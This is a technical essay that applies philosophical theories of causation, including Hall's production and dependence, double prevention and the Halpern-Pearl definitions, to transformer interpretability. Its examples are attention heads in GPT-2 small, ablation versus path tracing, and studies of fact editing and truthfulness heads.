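The roles of the S-inhibition heads and the name movers are not completely separate, because the S-inhibition heads directly affect the lead once the name movers are removed. A toy example leaves out this complication.

### Steering in numbers

Suppose a copying head at the last word can read from "Mary" or from "John", with attention scores $s_M$ and $s_J$. The softmax turns these into an attention weight for "Mary":

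$$A_M = \frac{e^{s_M}}{e^{s_M} + e^{s_J}}$$

The copying head raises the logit of each name by 4 times its attention weight on that name. Without the inhibiting head, both names have an attention score of 2. The inhibiting head, which comes earlier, adds a vector to the stream that changes the copying head's query and lowers the score of "John" by 3.

| | Without inhibition | With inhibition |
|---|---|---|
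| Scores of "Mary" and "John" | 2 and 2 | 2 and −1 |
| Attention to "Mary" | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Amount written for "Mary" | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Amount written for "John" | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Lead of "Mary" | 0 | 3.6 |

The inhibiting head wrote neither name, so its direct contribution to the lead is zero, but its total effect is 3.6, the whole lead. The copying head wrote everything for "Mary". The inhibition lowered only the attention score of "John", but the amount of "Mary" written still nearly doubled, because attention weights sum to one and the weight "John" lost went to "Mary".

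### Is steering double prevention?

Neither Hall nor Wang and colleagues discuss this case, so the classification has to come from Hall's definitions. The inhibiting head prevented attention to "John" that would have spoiled the answer, much as Billy stopped Enemy in the bombing example.

Nothing passed from Billy's fight to Suzy's plane, but a signal does pass from the inhibiting head to the copying head. The inhibiting head writes a vector into the stream at the last word, and the vector stays there for the copying head's query weights to read. This chain has no gap, so Locality gives no reason to deny that the inhibiting head helped produce the answer.

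Transitivity does give a reason. In the toy example, suppose we replace the first "John" with a word that isn't a name. Then there is no repetition to detect and no inhibition, but there is also no wrong name to read, so the copying head reads only "Mary" and the lead is 4. The lead depended on the inhibition and the inhibition depended on the first "John", yet without the first "John" the lead would have been slightly larger. This is the pattern of Billy tripping on his way to stop Suzy, where an event creates a threat and also sets off whatever removes it. (GPT-2 small is less tidy, since the second "John" would still be there to compete.)

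Intrinsicness is harder to apply. If the score of "John" had been −10 to begin with, the inhibiting head could have written the same vector, the copying head could have read it the same way, and the lead would have been 4.0 with or without that vector. So whether the inhibition mattered depended on the initial score of "John", just as the importance of Billy's shot depended on what Enemy's commanders intended. One could reply that the commanders were hundreds of miles from Suzy, while the score of "John" is part of the copying head's own calculation, so changing it changes the process itself.

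That reply depends on treating the copying head as a single unit. If we describe only whole heads, the inhibiting head changed what the copying head wrote, and that output raised "Mary", so the inhibiting head looks like an ordinary producer. Inside the copying head, however, the softmax term for "Mary" is $e^2$, about 7.4, in both runs. The inhibition shrinks only the term for "John" in the denominator, from 7.4 to 0.4. This is double prevention, because the inhibition removes something that would have diluted "Mary" and adds nothing to the route that carries it.

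The verdict on Hall's AND gate changes in the same way when we look inside the gate. His formal definition of production agrees with the finer description here. If "Mary" had been the only name in the prompt, the model would have reached the answer without inhibition, so the inhibiting signal is not part of the minimally sufficient set. The lead depended on the inhibiting head at both levels of description.

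### Schaffer's gun

If removing an obstacle never counts as production, many ordinary causes are not producers. *Causation by Disconnection* (Schaffer 2000) argues, against theories like those of Salmon and Dowe, that some causes have no physical connection to their effects. Its best-known example is a gun in which a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, and the spring drives the striker into the cartridge. The trigger does not push the spring, but pulling it clearly causes the shot.

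In another of Schaffer's examples, a muscle fibre contracts when calcium stops the protein tropomyosin from preventing contraction. Suzy needs her muscles to throw a rock, so even this standard example of production seems to have a disconnection near its start.

Hall can accept that the shot merely depends on pulling the trigger, because he regards dependence as a kind of causation. The argument is more awkward for anyone who thinks only production is causation. Michael Moore, who writes on causation and legal responsibility, denies that double prevention is ever causation, but admits that shooting someone in the heart looks as bad as stabbing them there. According to *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023), Moore has to call the shooter's act a "near-cause" and cannot define the term.

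Skow replies that double prevention comes in two kinds, interrupting and blocking, and that only interrupting is causation. In interrupting double prevention, an obstacle is already holding the main process back, and the cause makes the obstacle stop doing so. For example, the sear may have been pressing against the spring for an hour when someone pulls the trigger. In blocking double prevention, the cause stops the obstacle before it holds anything back. A pilot shot down on his way to attack a bomber has not yet hindered the bomber.

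He supports this by showing that the standard arguments against double prevention apply only to blocking. The sear touches the spring, so there is no spatial gap between them. Transitivity can fail when a threat is cancelled before it does anything, but something that is already holding a process back has, by definition, had an effect. When the sear stops pressing, that is a change, not a mere absence.

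On Skow's distinction, steering in a transformer is blocking. The S-inhibition heads finish in layer 8, before the name movers compute their attention in layers 9 and 10. The inhibiting signal is therefore already in the stream, and attention to "John" never holds back the copying of "Mary". So Skow would presumably deny that the S-inhibition heads cause the answer. His argument from Locality doesn't support that denial, because every step in this case of blocking connects to the next. The failure of Transitivity is the better reason for agreeing with him.

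James Woodward argues instead that people call double prevention causation when the dependence is stable, meaning that it would survive many changes in the circumstances. The dependence on the S-inhibition heads holds across many names and sentence templates, so people should be fairly willing to call these heads causes. Skow thinks stability is the wrong test. Suppose two pillars lean on each other and Suzy pushes one away, so the other falls. If the temperature of the room had been slightly different, someone else would have pushed the pillar had Suzy not done so. The dependence on her push is therefore very fragile, but the push still seems to be a cause.

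The gun example is a reason not to look only for production when studying the causes of a network's behavior. Whatever we call the S-inhibition heads, we cannot explain why the model wrote "Mary" and not "John" without including them.

### What fixed attention patterns hide

Several tracing methods leave such heads out. Attribution graphs, for example, hold every attention pattern at its recorded value so that contributions add up exactly. In the toy example, such a graph would treat the weights of 0.95 and 0.05 as fixed. It would trace the whole lead of 3.6 to the copying head and the names it read, and would assign the inhibiting head no credit for its effect on the query.

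Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap made attribution graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows where the name came from but not why the model attended to that position.

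Their extension uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of what the stream contains at two positions. They first rewrite the stream at each position as a sum of features, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a vector with only a few active features. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $f_i$ at the query position, and feature $j$ has activation $b_j$ and direction $g_j$ at the key position, the score is

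$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left( f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j \right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features added to the score. A second calculation works out how much each head contributed to a connection in the graph, so that a researcher knows which heads' scores to examine.

For the heads that carried "Sally", the attention scores came partly from a general search for names and partly from a more specific search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of where these heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required altering between 3% and 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns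 of the others. Other heads had apparently been making up for the loss by changing where they attended, so compensation affects steering as well.

In another case, steering was most of the computation. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, fairly similar features at "banana" fed the features that led to the answer. The graphs differed mainly in which heads carried the connection. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

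The extension can still miss inhibition. In the toy example, the score of "Mary" is 2, and none of it comes from the inhibiting head. That head's −3 appears only in the score of "John", the position that the copying head largely ignored. Someone trying to explain why the copying head attended to "Mary" by looking only at the terms for "Mary" will therefore miss the reason. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that, although they compute the terms for every position, they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory ones that matter.

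One way to include this competition is to ask how the lead $F$ responds to each score. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), which concerns vision models that written words in an image can mislead, derives the slope for an attention head:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j \,(V_j - F)$$

Here $A_j$ is the attention to position $j$ and $V_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to that position. For the toy example, $V_j$ is 4 for "Mary" and −4 for "John". In the run with inhibition, the slope for "John" is 0.047 × (−4 − 3.6), or about −0.36, so the position does show up. But multiplying the slope by the score change of −3 gives an effect of only 1.1, less than a third of the true 3.6, because the copying head already attends to "John" so little in this run that small changes in the score barely affect its output.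 A slope measured in a successful run can therefore seriously understate how much the steering contributed to that success.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) avoids this by intervening. It removes a feature from the input to a head's query, leaves the keys alone, and compares the whole attention pattern before and after. Inhibition of "John" would show up in that comparison. However, the method reports the largest change over a million tokens, so it shows what a feature can do to a head but not what the feature did in a given run.

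*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces more of the chain, starting from the components that directly affect the answer. For each head among them, it looks for the small set of earlier contributions responsible for where that head attended, then repeats the search for the components that wrote those contributions. This trace can lead from the answer to the name movers and then to the heads that steer them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates what a head attends to by default from what the features in a particular text add, which helps to distinguish steering from the default.

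Other papers change the units of analysis. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interpretable parts of a head's query and key vectors without training a separate network to supply the features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the weights instead of the activations and writes each attention score as a sum over pairs of weight components.

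These methods recover what went into a score in the actual run, which is evidence about production of the score. The step from scores to attention weights is different, because a negative term at "John" increases the attention to "Mary" only by reducing the attention to "John". A trace with an arrow from the inhibiting head to the answer therefore includes a case of double prevention.

### Heads that write against the answer

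Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, do carry the answer, but with the wrong sign. When the researchers reversed the sign of each head's output, the name the head had read was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

McDougall and colleagues explained this behaviour as copy suppression. Earlier heads write a prediction, such as "Mary", to the stream at the last word. A negative head's query picks up that prediction and matches it with the same word in the prompt. The head attends there and lowers the word's score. The name movers therefore steer the negative heads much as the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, but this steering works against the answer. This explanation also fits Wang and colleagues' observation that head 10.7 went from opposing "Mary" to slightly supporting it once they removed the name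 movers.

Wang and colleagues guess that training preserves heads that oppose a correct answer because they make the model less confident, and training penalises confident mistakes heavily. These heads also lower the logit of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, so they are not specific to this task.

Ablating the negative heads one at a time gives a poor idea of how strongly they oppose the answer. These are the leads when only the 26 heads of the circuit are working:

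| Negative heads removed | Lead of the right name |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| Both | 4.07 |

Removing head 11.10 raises the lead by only 0.03 when head 10.7 is intact, but by 0.80 when 10.7 has been removed. Copy suppression would explain this if 10.7 usually lowers the prediction of "Mary" before 11.10 reads it. Without 10.7, head 11.10 would have more to suppress and would do most of the suppression. On this reading, which Wang and colleagues do not propose, 11.10 is mostly a backup for 10.7 in suppressing the answer.

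Whether the negative heads are causes depends on which effect we consider. They did not help produce the answer "Mary", and the answer did not depend on them, since "Mary" would have won by more without them. But the lead was 3.10 instead of 4.07 because of what they wrote. At least as a pair, they helped produce the size of the lead, and that size depended on them.

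## Whether refined counterfactual tests make production unnecessary

Removing head A alone doesn't change the output of either toy network, even though A writes 1 in both. In the capped network, B also writes 1 and the output cannot go higher. In the standby network, B writes 1 only if A doesn't. Production explains why A still counts as a cause. But if a more careful counterfactual test also picks out A, we could explain redundant components by dependence alone.

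### Mueller's argument for counterfactuals

Mueller thinks counterfactual theories are sufficient for interpreting networks if researchers read the results correctly, and he raises objections to several alternatives. Regularity theories, which define a cause as something its effect regularly follows, reduce to correlation and would count components that make no difference as causes. Inferential theories, which use rules to derive effects from causes, have made progress on overdetermination, but he doubts that researchers could get good evidence that such causes are more than strong correlations. Another theory counts something as a cause if mentioning it allows a shorter description of the effect. He objects that the variables that describe an effect may not be the ones that bring it about.

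He adds that many people turned to such theories because counterfactuals are hard to observe, as in clinical trials, not because counterfactuals give a wrong account of causation. Counterfactuals are easy to observe in a neural network.

This is a good reason to rely on interventions as evidence, but a weaker reason to give up production. Hall didn't introduce production to make up for missing data. Even if we know exactly what would have happened without Suzy's throw, it's still true that her rock shattered the bottle and that the bottle would have shattered anyway.

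To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends testing components in two directions. A researcher keeps a component if removing it harms the behaviour, or if injecting a high activation when it is inactive brings the behaviour about. This test finds both heads in both toy networks, because the output is 0 with A and B switched off, and switching on either one raises it to 1. That is the right result for someone who wants a list of every component that could matter, but it doesn't show that B was inactive in the unaltered run of the standby network.

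Mueller also answers the reply that these puzzles concern yes-or-no causes, whereas networks deal in continuous quantities. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar move in 2000 by defining causation as influence on how an effect occurs, not just on whether it does. This helps with partial contributors but not with the standby network. There, B makes up for any change in A, as the Smart Rock would for Suzy's throw, so A has no influence on the output. Mueller also points out that researchers usually turn continuous effects back into yes-or-no causes by keeping only the components whose effects exceed some threshold.

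### Lewis's chains

Lewis earlier proposed that $c$ causes $e$ if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. The effect need not depend on $c$.

To apply this to the standby network, we need a step between A and the output. What A writes stays in the residual stream after B has read it. Call the value that reaches the last step $d$, so that $d = a$ and $y = d + b$. If we delete $d$, the output falls to 0, because B has already written 0 and can no longer respond. The output depends on $d$, and $d$ depends on A, so A is a cause. B wrote nothing that we could delete, and no chain of dependence leads from B to the output.

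The method fails in the capped network. Wherever we delete A's signal, B's signal keeps the output at 1, so the chain from A has no last link. The same is true of the chain from B.

Lewis's chains also count too many things as causes, because they make causation transitive by definition. In the hiker example, the boulder would be a cause of the hiker's survival. In a network, the chains correctly identify a main head with a backup as a cause, but they miss duplicate components and include some threats that the network itself cancelled.

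### Holding other components fixed

McGrath and colleagues left open whether the ablated layer or the parts that compensate for it are responsible for an effect. Theories of actual causation are meant for questions like this, since they try to define what caused what in a particular case. The best known comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They proposed two versions together, in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern proposed a third alone in 2015 (*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, 2024). He calls them the original, updated and modified definitions in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

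Their main idea is to test for dependence while holding some other variables fixed. Let $W$ be a set of other components and $W(x)$ what they wrote on prompt $x$ in the unaltered run. Under the modified definition, component $C$ passes the test if, for some replacement $c'$ and some choice of $W$,

$$Y(x;\, C = c',\ W = W(x)) \neq Y(x)$$

$W$ can be empty, which gives ordinary dependence. The candidate can also be a group of components, as long as no smaller part of the group passes the test.

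The two earlier versions also let us hold $W$ at values it didn't have in the unaltered run. On its own, this would make almost anything count as a cause, so both versions require that the effect still occur when $W$ has these values and $C$ has its original value.

Suppose each head in the toy networks writes only 0 or 1, and the effect is an output of at least 1. In the standby network, B wrote 0. If we hold B at 0 and remove A, the output falls to 0, so A is a cause under all three versions. B is not a cause under any of them, because changing its 0 to 1 would never bring the output below 1.

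In the capped network, B wrote 1. If we hold B at 1 and remove A, the output stays at 1, so under the modified definition A is not a cause on its own, and neither is B. Removing both lowers the output, so the pair is the cause and each head is part of it. The earlier versions of the definition let us set B to 0 first. The output is then 1 with A and 0 without it, so A is a cause on its own, and so is B by the same reasoning.

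Halpern doesn't regard the modified result as a defect. He says that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under the modified definition, and he proves that any such part is a full cause under both earlier versions. He also admits that he knows no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

### A definition between the two concepts

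In *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens give a single definition of causation based on production. They hold that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, and that production is necessary but not sufficient. Their notion of production is broader than Hall's. Roughly, a fact directly produces an effect if it belongs to a set of actual facts that was sufficient for the effect by the time the effect occurred, and that would not have been sufficient without that fact. Indirect production is a chain of such steps. The facts can include absences, so Billy's shot helps to produce the bombing, and both inputs of Hall's AND gate are producers however finely we describe the inside of the box.

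They prove that $e$ depends on $c$ exactly when two conditions hold:

1. In the actual case, $c$ produces $e$.
2. In the case without $c$, the absence of $c$ produces the absence of $e$.

For causation they keep the first condition and weaken the second. The absence of $c$ only has to fail to produce $e$.

The second condition comes from an example about a railway switch. An engineer flips the switch to send a train down the left track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Flipping the switch helped produce the train's arrival, but leaving it alone would have helped produce the same arrival by the other track. Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive.

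In the capped network, both heads are causes on this definition, because each produces the output and the silence of either would produce nothing. In the standby network, A's silence would make B write 1, which would produce the same output. This case has the same structure as the railway switch case, so A is not a cause.

For Beckers and Vennekens, a backup stops an event from being a cause only if the backup is certain to work. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy would have, but he might have missed, so they count Suzy's throw as a cause. By contrast, when a fielder catches a cricket ball heading for a brick wall with a window behind it, most people don't think the catch saved the window, because nobody seriously expects the wall to fail.

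This is hard to carry over to a network whose weights we know. Beckers and Vennekens allow that the uncertainty about Billy's aim may mean either that there is no fact about whether he would have hit or that we don't know it. The first reading doesn't fit the network, because on a given prompt there is a fact about what B would do without A. On the second reading, A would be a cause until someone ran the ablation and found that B takes over completely. In practice, few backup heads restore everything that was lost, so the main head will often count as a cause by ordinary dependence.

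The table gives the verdicts on both networks.

| Test | A in the capped network | B in the capped network | A in the standby network | B in the standby network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dependence | No | No | No | No |
| Lewis's chains | No | No | Cause | No |
| Earlier Halpern-Pearl versions | Cause | Cause | Cause | No |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl version | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause | No |
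| Beckers and Vennekens | Cause | Cause | No | No |
| Hall's production | Producer | Producer | Producer | No |

The earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition agree with Hall's production about every head, and the modified version does too if we count parts of causes as causes. So the objection to production succeeds for these two networks.

### The direct effect is also a counterfactual

Interpretability researchers already use tests of this form. They measure a direct effect when $W$ contains every other component and a total effect when $W$ is empty. Path patching falls between the two because it holds some components fixed and lets others respond.

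Refined counterfactual tests blur the line between testing dependence and tracing production, because the direct effect of a zero ablation equals the direct contribution when the normalisation factor is fixed. If a head supplied 1.2 logits, zeroing its output while every other component stayed the same would remove those 1.2 logits. Likewise, testing the last link in Lewis's chain by deleting A's signal after B has read it measures A's direct effect.

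Hall's definition of production also uses counterfactuals. To show that A is a producer in the capped network, we compare the actual run with a blueprint in which only A writes. The earlier Halpern-Pearl versions use that same altered run, with B set to 0. Hall uses the comparison differently, to ask whether the actual run contains a copy of the process in the blueprint.

Reading and freezing give different results when a step isn't a plain sum. In the capped network, A writes 1, but its direct effect is 0 because B's output is held at 1, which is enough to reach the cap without A.

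Two recent experiments held components fixed in this way, though neither was designed to apply a theory of actual causation. Kamath and colleagues froze attention patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gupta and colleagues held attention heads fixed in Pythia-12B. In Pythia-12B, the lead fell by 0.58 logits when every later component was free to respond, and by about 0.88 when the heads that compensated most were held fixed. Holding everything else fixed would by definition have given a fall of 0.85. All three numbers are correct answers to counterfactual questions about the same heads.

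### Choosing what to hold fixed

If the answer depends on what we hold fixed, we need a reason for the choice. Beckers and Vennekens make this point against Halpern and Pearl. For the case where Suzy's rock arrives first, the Halpern-Pearl test has us suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and that Billy's rock still fails to hit. But Billy's aim was good, and the test doesn't account for the fact that his rock failed to hit the bottle only because Suzy's had already broken it. Similarly, in the standby network we suppose that A writes nothing and B still writes nothing, which the network would never do without interference.

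Someone who uses the concept of production can justify holding B at 0, because B added nothing in the unaltered run and holding it there isolates what A supplied. Halpern's modified definition avoids appealing to production by uniformly allowing any variable to be held at its actual value. This rule is simpler and improves on the original version. Halpern (2008) recalls in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that Hopkins and Pearl had shown the original limits on $W$ to be too liberal, which led to the 2005 revision.

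However, the uniform rule has trouble with erasure. In McGrath and colleagues' toy models of self-repair and erasure, $y = x + f$. Suppose $x = 3$ in an unaltered run, and we then hold $f$ at its actual value and set $x$ to 0.

| Model | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ | $y$ with $x$ set to 0 and $f$ held fixed | Direct effect of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Erasure | 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

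The modified definition counts $x$ as a cause of the value of $y$ in both models, and the direct effect is 3 in both. But all of $y$ came from $x$ in the first model, while nothing from $x$ was left in the second. To tell the models apart, we have to look at what $f$ wrote in response to $x$.

The definition also treats steering and copying alike. Because $W$ can be empty, anything the effect depends on is a cause, including a head that only keeps another head from reading "John". We could separate the two by holding the copying head's attention weights fixed. Removing the inhibiting head would then change nothing, while removing the copying head would still destroy the lead. So a counterfactual test can distinguish steering from copying. But the Halpern-Pearl definitions require only that some suitable choice of $W$ reveal dependence, and someone who insists on this particular choice is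 already interested in which head carried the name.

Tests of whole circuits have a related problem. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on choosing between rival circuits, treats a circuit as one component and the rest of a small network as its environment. Several circuits got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. One circuit scored higher than the others only when the test covered what the environment could do without the circuit and whether the circuit needed the environment. Even then, versions of this circuit with the same nodes but different connections scored the same. The post concludes that such results are sensitive to the assumptions of the causal framework. It lists alternatives to structural causal models but does not use a definition of actual causation.

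### Same equations, different verdicts

It is fairly easy to find two systems that respond identically to every input but differ in what causes what. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) presents a program that computes causes from neuron diagrams like Hall's. In one example, a general and a major both order a private to charge. In the simplest diagram, the program returns either order as a cause. If the diagram also shows the general's order blocking the major's, the program returns only the general's, although the private charges under exactly the same combinations of orders. A refined counterfactual test can distinguish the two cases, because the equations inside the diagrams differ.

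A harder problem arises when those equations match too. Beckers and Vennekens discuss an example from the philosopher Brad Weslake. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard then adds an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it or Billy's does. Both conditions hold in each case. Most people say that each rock helped break the bottle but that the antidote did not save the victim. A test that uses only the equations and the actual values must give the same result for the two cases.

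Beckers and Vennekens separate them by adding information about timing. The assassin's decision came first, so the coffee was already safe when the bodyguard added the antidote. They accept that if the bodyguard had acted first, the antidote would count as a cause, though this may sound odd.

Hall's concept of production separates the cases differently. A rock throw is an event that can produce a shattering, while the absence of poison cannot produce anything and the antidote had nothing to counteract. But the example is also awkward for Hall. The antidote would have worked, so the survival doesn't depend on the assassin's decision either, and on Hall's two-concept view the decision is not a cause in either sense. According to Beckers and Vennekens, an almost identical example led Hall to abandon that view and develop a different definition in *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007).

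A network can have the same structure. Suppose head C writes 1 for "Mary". A suppressing head would write −1 if it received a trigger, unless a guard head blocked it. On this prompt the trigger is absent and the guard is active. Adding the trigger or silencing the guard leaves the output at 1, but doing both lowers it to 0. This is the pattern of the capped network, with the guard and the missing trigger in place of A and B. The earlier Halpern-Pearl versions count each as a cause of the output, and the modified version counts the two together as one cause. Yet C wrote the whole answer, and the guard blocked nothing because the suppressing head received no trigger.

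Halpern responds to such problems by adding a theory of defaults, which specifies what normally holds. He writes in the 2008 paper that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations". We have a rough idea of what is normal for people; for example, most of them don't poison coffee. For an attention head, the normal output might be zero, its average output, or its output on a similar prompt. Researchers choose among the same options when they pick a replacement value for an ablation.

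The objection is less serious for networks than for stories, because the full equations of a transformer show what each component adds to the residual stream as well as which combinations lead to which output. In the capped network, A and B each add 1 towards the answer before the cap applies. In the other network, C adds 1 and the guard adds 0. A test that only checks whether the output changes does not use that difference.

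## What ablation and path tracing are each evidence for

A component's direct contribution in the unaltered run and the effect of ablating it are separate measurements, and each can be large or small. The table sorts the four combinations using Hall's definitions and the toy networks, not a published scheme.

| Direct contribution | Ablation effect | Arrangements that fit | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
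| Large | Large | A producer that nothing fully replaces, such as a partial contributor | Compare the two sizes. If the ablation effect is larger, patch paths to later components to find which of them also relied on this one |
| Large | Small | A duplicate, a main head with a backup, or a signal that a later component erases | Ablate the component and read what the others write |
| Small | Large | A component that steers others, or an early supplier of later ones | Ablate it again with later attention patterns held fixed |
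| Small | Small | An idle component or a silent backup | Ablate the components with large contributions, then measure this one again |

In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 has a large contribution but a small ablation effect. The S-inhibition heads have small contributions but a large ablation effect, at least as a group. Both are small for backup head 10.2.

Sometimes a component contributes a lot to the model's answer, but ablating it has little effect. If another component begins to support the answer after the ablation, that component is a backup. If another component only opposes the answer less, it had been erasing the first component's signal. If no other component changes, apart from rescaling by normalisation, the first component probably has a duplicate, and ablating both should destroy the behaviour.

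A component can make a small contribution but have a large effect when ablated. If that effect disappears when later attention patterns are held fixed, the component was steering those patterns. Otherwise, it probably supplied something that later components passed on.

An early component will seem to contribute nothing if its signal reaches the answer only through other components and a duplicate supplies the same signal. Ablating it alone changes nothing because the duplicate remains. Removing the late heads won't reveal its contribution either. Inserting its output into a run on a corrupted prompt might, because the duplicate's signal is missing there.

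### Which relation matters for which purpose

Hall asks which of his two relations matters for decisions, for persistence through time, and for explanation. For decisions, it is dependence. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and it is certain to win if you sit out but will probably lose if you play. If you play and the team wins, you will have helped produce the win. Choosing by what your action might produce would therefore lead you to play, which is clearly the wrong choice. Some people also want to have helped produce the win, but then production is part of the outcome they value, and they should still choose by how that outcome depends on what they do.

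Persistence requires production, not dependence. For an electron now and an electron a moment later to be the same particle, the earlier stage must help produce the later one. Preventing something that would have prevented the later stage is not enough. It also doesn't matter whether another process would have put an electron in the same place anyway. Similarly, the "Mary" that a researcher reads after layer 11 of the residual stream is the one that head 9.9 wrote in layer 9 only if the earlier signal helped produce the later one, even if another head would have written "Mary" had head 9.9 not done so.

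We use both production and dependence to explain events. If we ask what led up to the window breaking, the answer is that Suzy threw a rock. If we ask why it broke given that Billy was running to stop her, the answer is that he tripped. Hall points out that "Why did the window break?" can express either question.

Ablation is the relevant evidence for deciding whether to prune a head, which means deleting it to save computation. Zero is the natural replacement for the head's output, because a deleted head writes nothing. The test should also remove every head on the list together, since the capped network can lose either of its heads with little effect, but not both. A trace alone could mislead us into keeping head 9.9, although GPT-2 small loses little on the sentences about names without it.

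Predicting how a model will behave after some other change also requires evidence of dependence, but an ablation provides it only if the planned change resembles the ablation. Further training may change many components slightly, and removing one head doesn't test the effect of that. The safest test is to make the change and run the model. Tracing can suggest which prompts to try. For example, Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small detects a repeated name led them to try sentences that repeat both names, and the model made far more errors on these.

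As in Hall's example, we need both kinds of evidence to explain a single answer. The name movers copied "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. They copied "Mary" rather than "John", which occurs twice and was also available to copy, because the S-inhibition heads directed them away from "John".

It is often unclear which question a published claim answers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They used Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, patching may show that changing some components shifts the output on average, while the paper calls those components "the" circuit. This was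 a pilot study, and its result depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs like "encodes", so it is better evidence about wording than about whether the findings are wrong.

Direct contributions don't fit this ladder neatly. They come from observation, the lowest rung, but they are more than correlations because the network computes the logit by adding them up. Joshi and colleagues also consider claims about particular cases largely unverifiable without further supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single head, since anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with a chosen replacement for the head's output. Their caution applies better to claims about concepts, such as what a model would have done without its concept of honesty, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change to test them.

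### Editing a fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly.

To locate each fact, they used a method called Causal Tracing. Despite its name, this is an insertion test, not path tracing. It adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Space Needle", and then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers. The score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

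$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the original prompt and 0.001 on the noised one. If restoring some layers raised that probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

They then edited the weights of one MLP layer at a time with a method called ROME, so that the model would, for example, say that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. If Causal Tracing had identified the best place to edit, edits should have worked better at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success across all edits, and adding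 the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The tracing effect helped most clearly when the task was to force the model to give the true answer to a noised prompt, which is the task most like Causal Tracing.

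Hase and colleagues conclude that Causal Tracing shows where the network carries information, which is a different question from where to intervene when editing. This resembles Hall's distinction, but Causal Tracing is also an intervention, so the result isn't simply a case of production failing to predict dependence. Restoring an activation in a damaged run and rewriting weights in a normal one are different counterfactuals. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others have accumulated, which would mean that many layers could store a fact even though only some do.

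Mueller wonders whether the causes that single ablations miss also help explain the poor match. In the same paper, he suggests that finding the components that measurably affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning. Hase and colleagues' results make that doubtful for editing, at least if the aim is to choose the best layer.

Later work also casts doubt on the reverse inference, from a successful edit to the location of a behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads where it worked best. Adding a fixed "truthful" direction to these heads improved the model's answers much more than doing the same to 16 random heads, which looked like good evidence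 that the selected heads were special.

The advantage mostly disappeared when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. Optimised edits to the selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but so did optimised edits to random sets of 16. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that worked equally well alone, none of which had stood out in the classifier test. The originally selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have had some connection with truthfulness.

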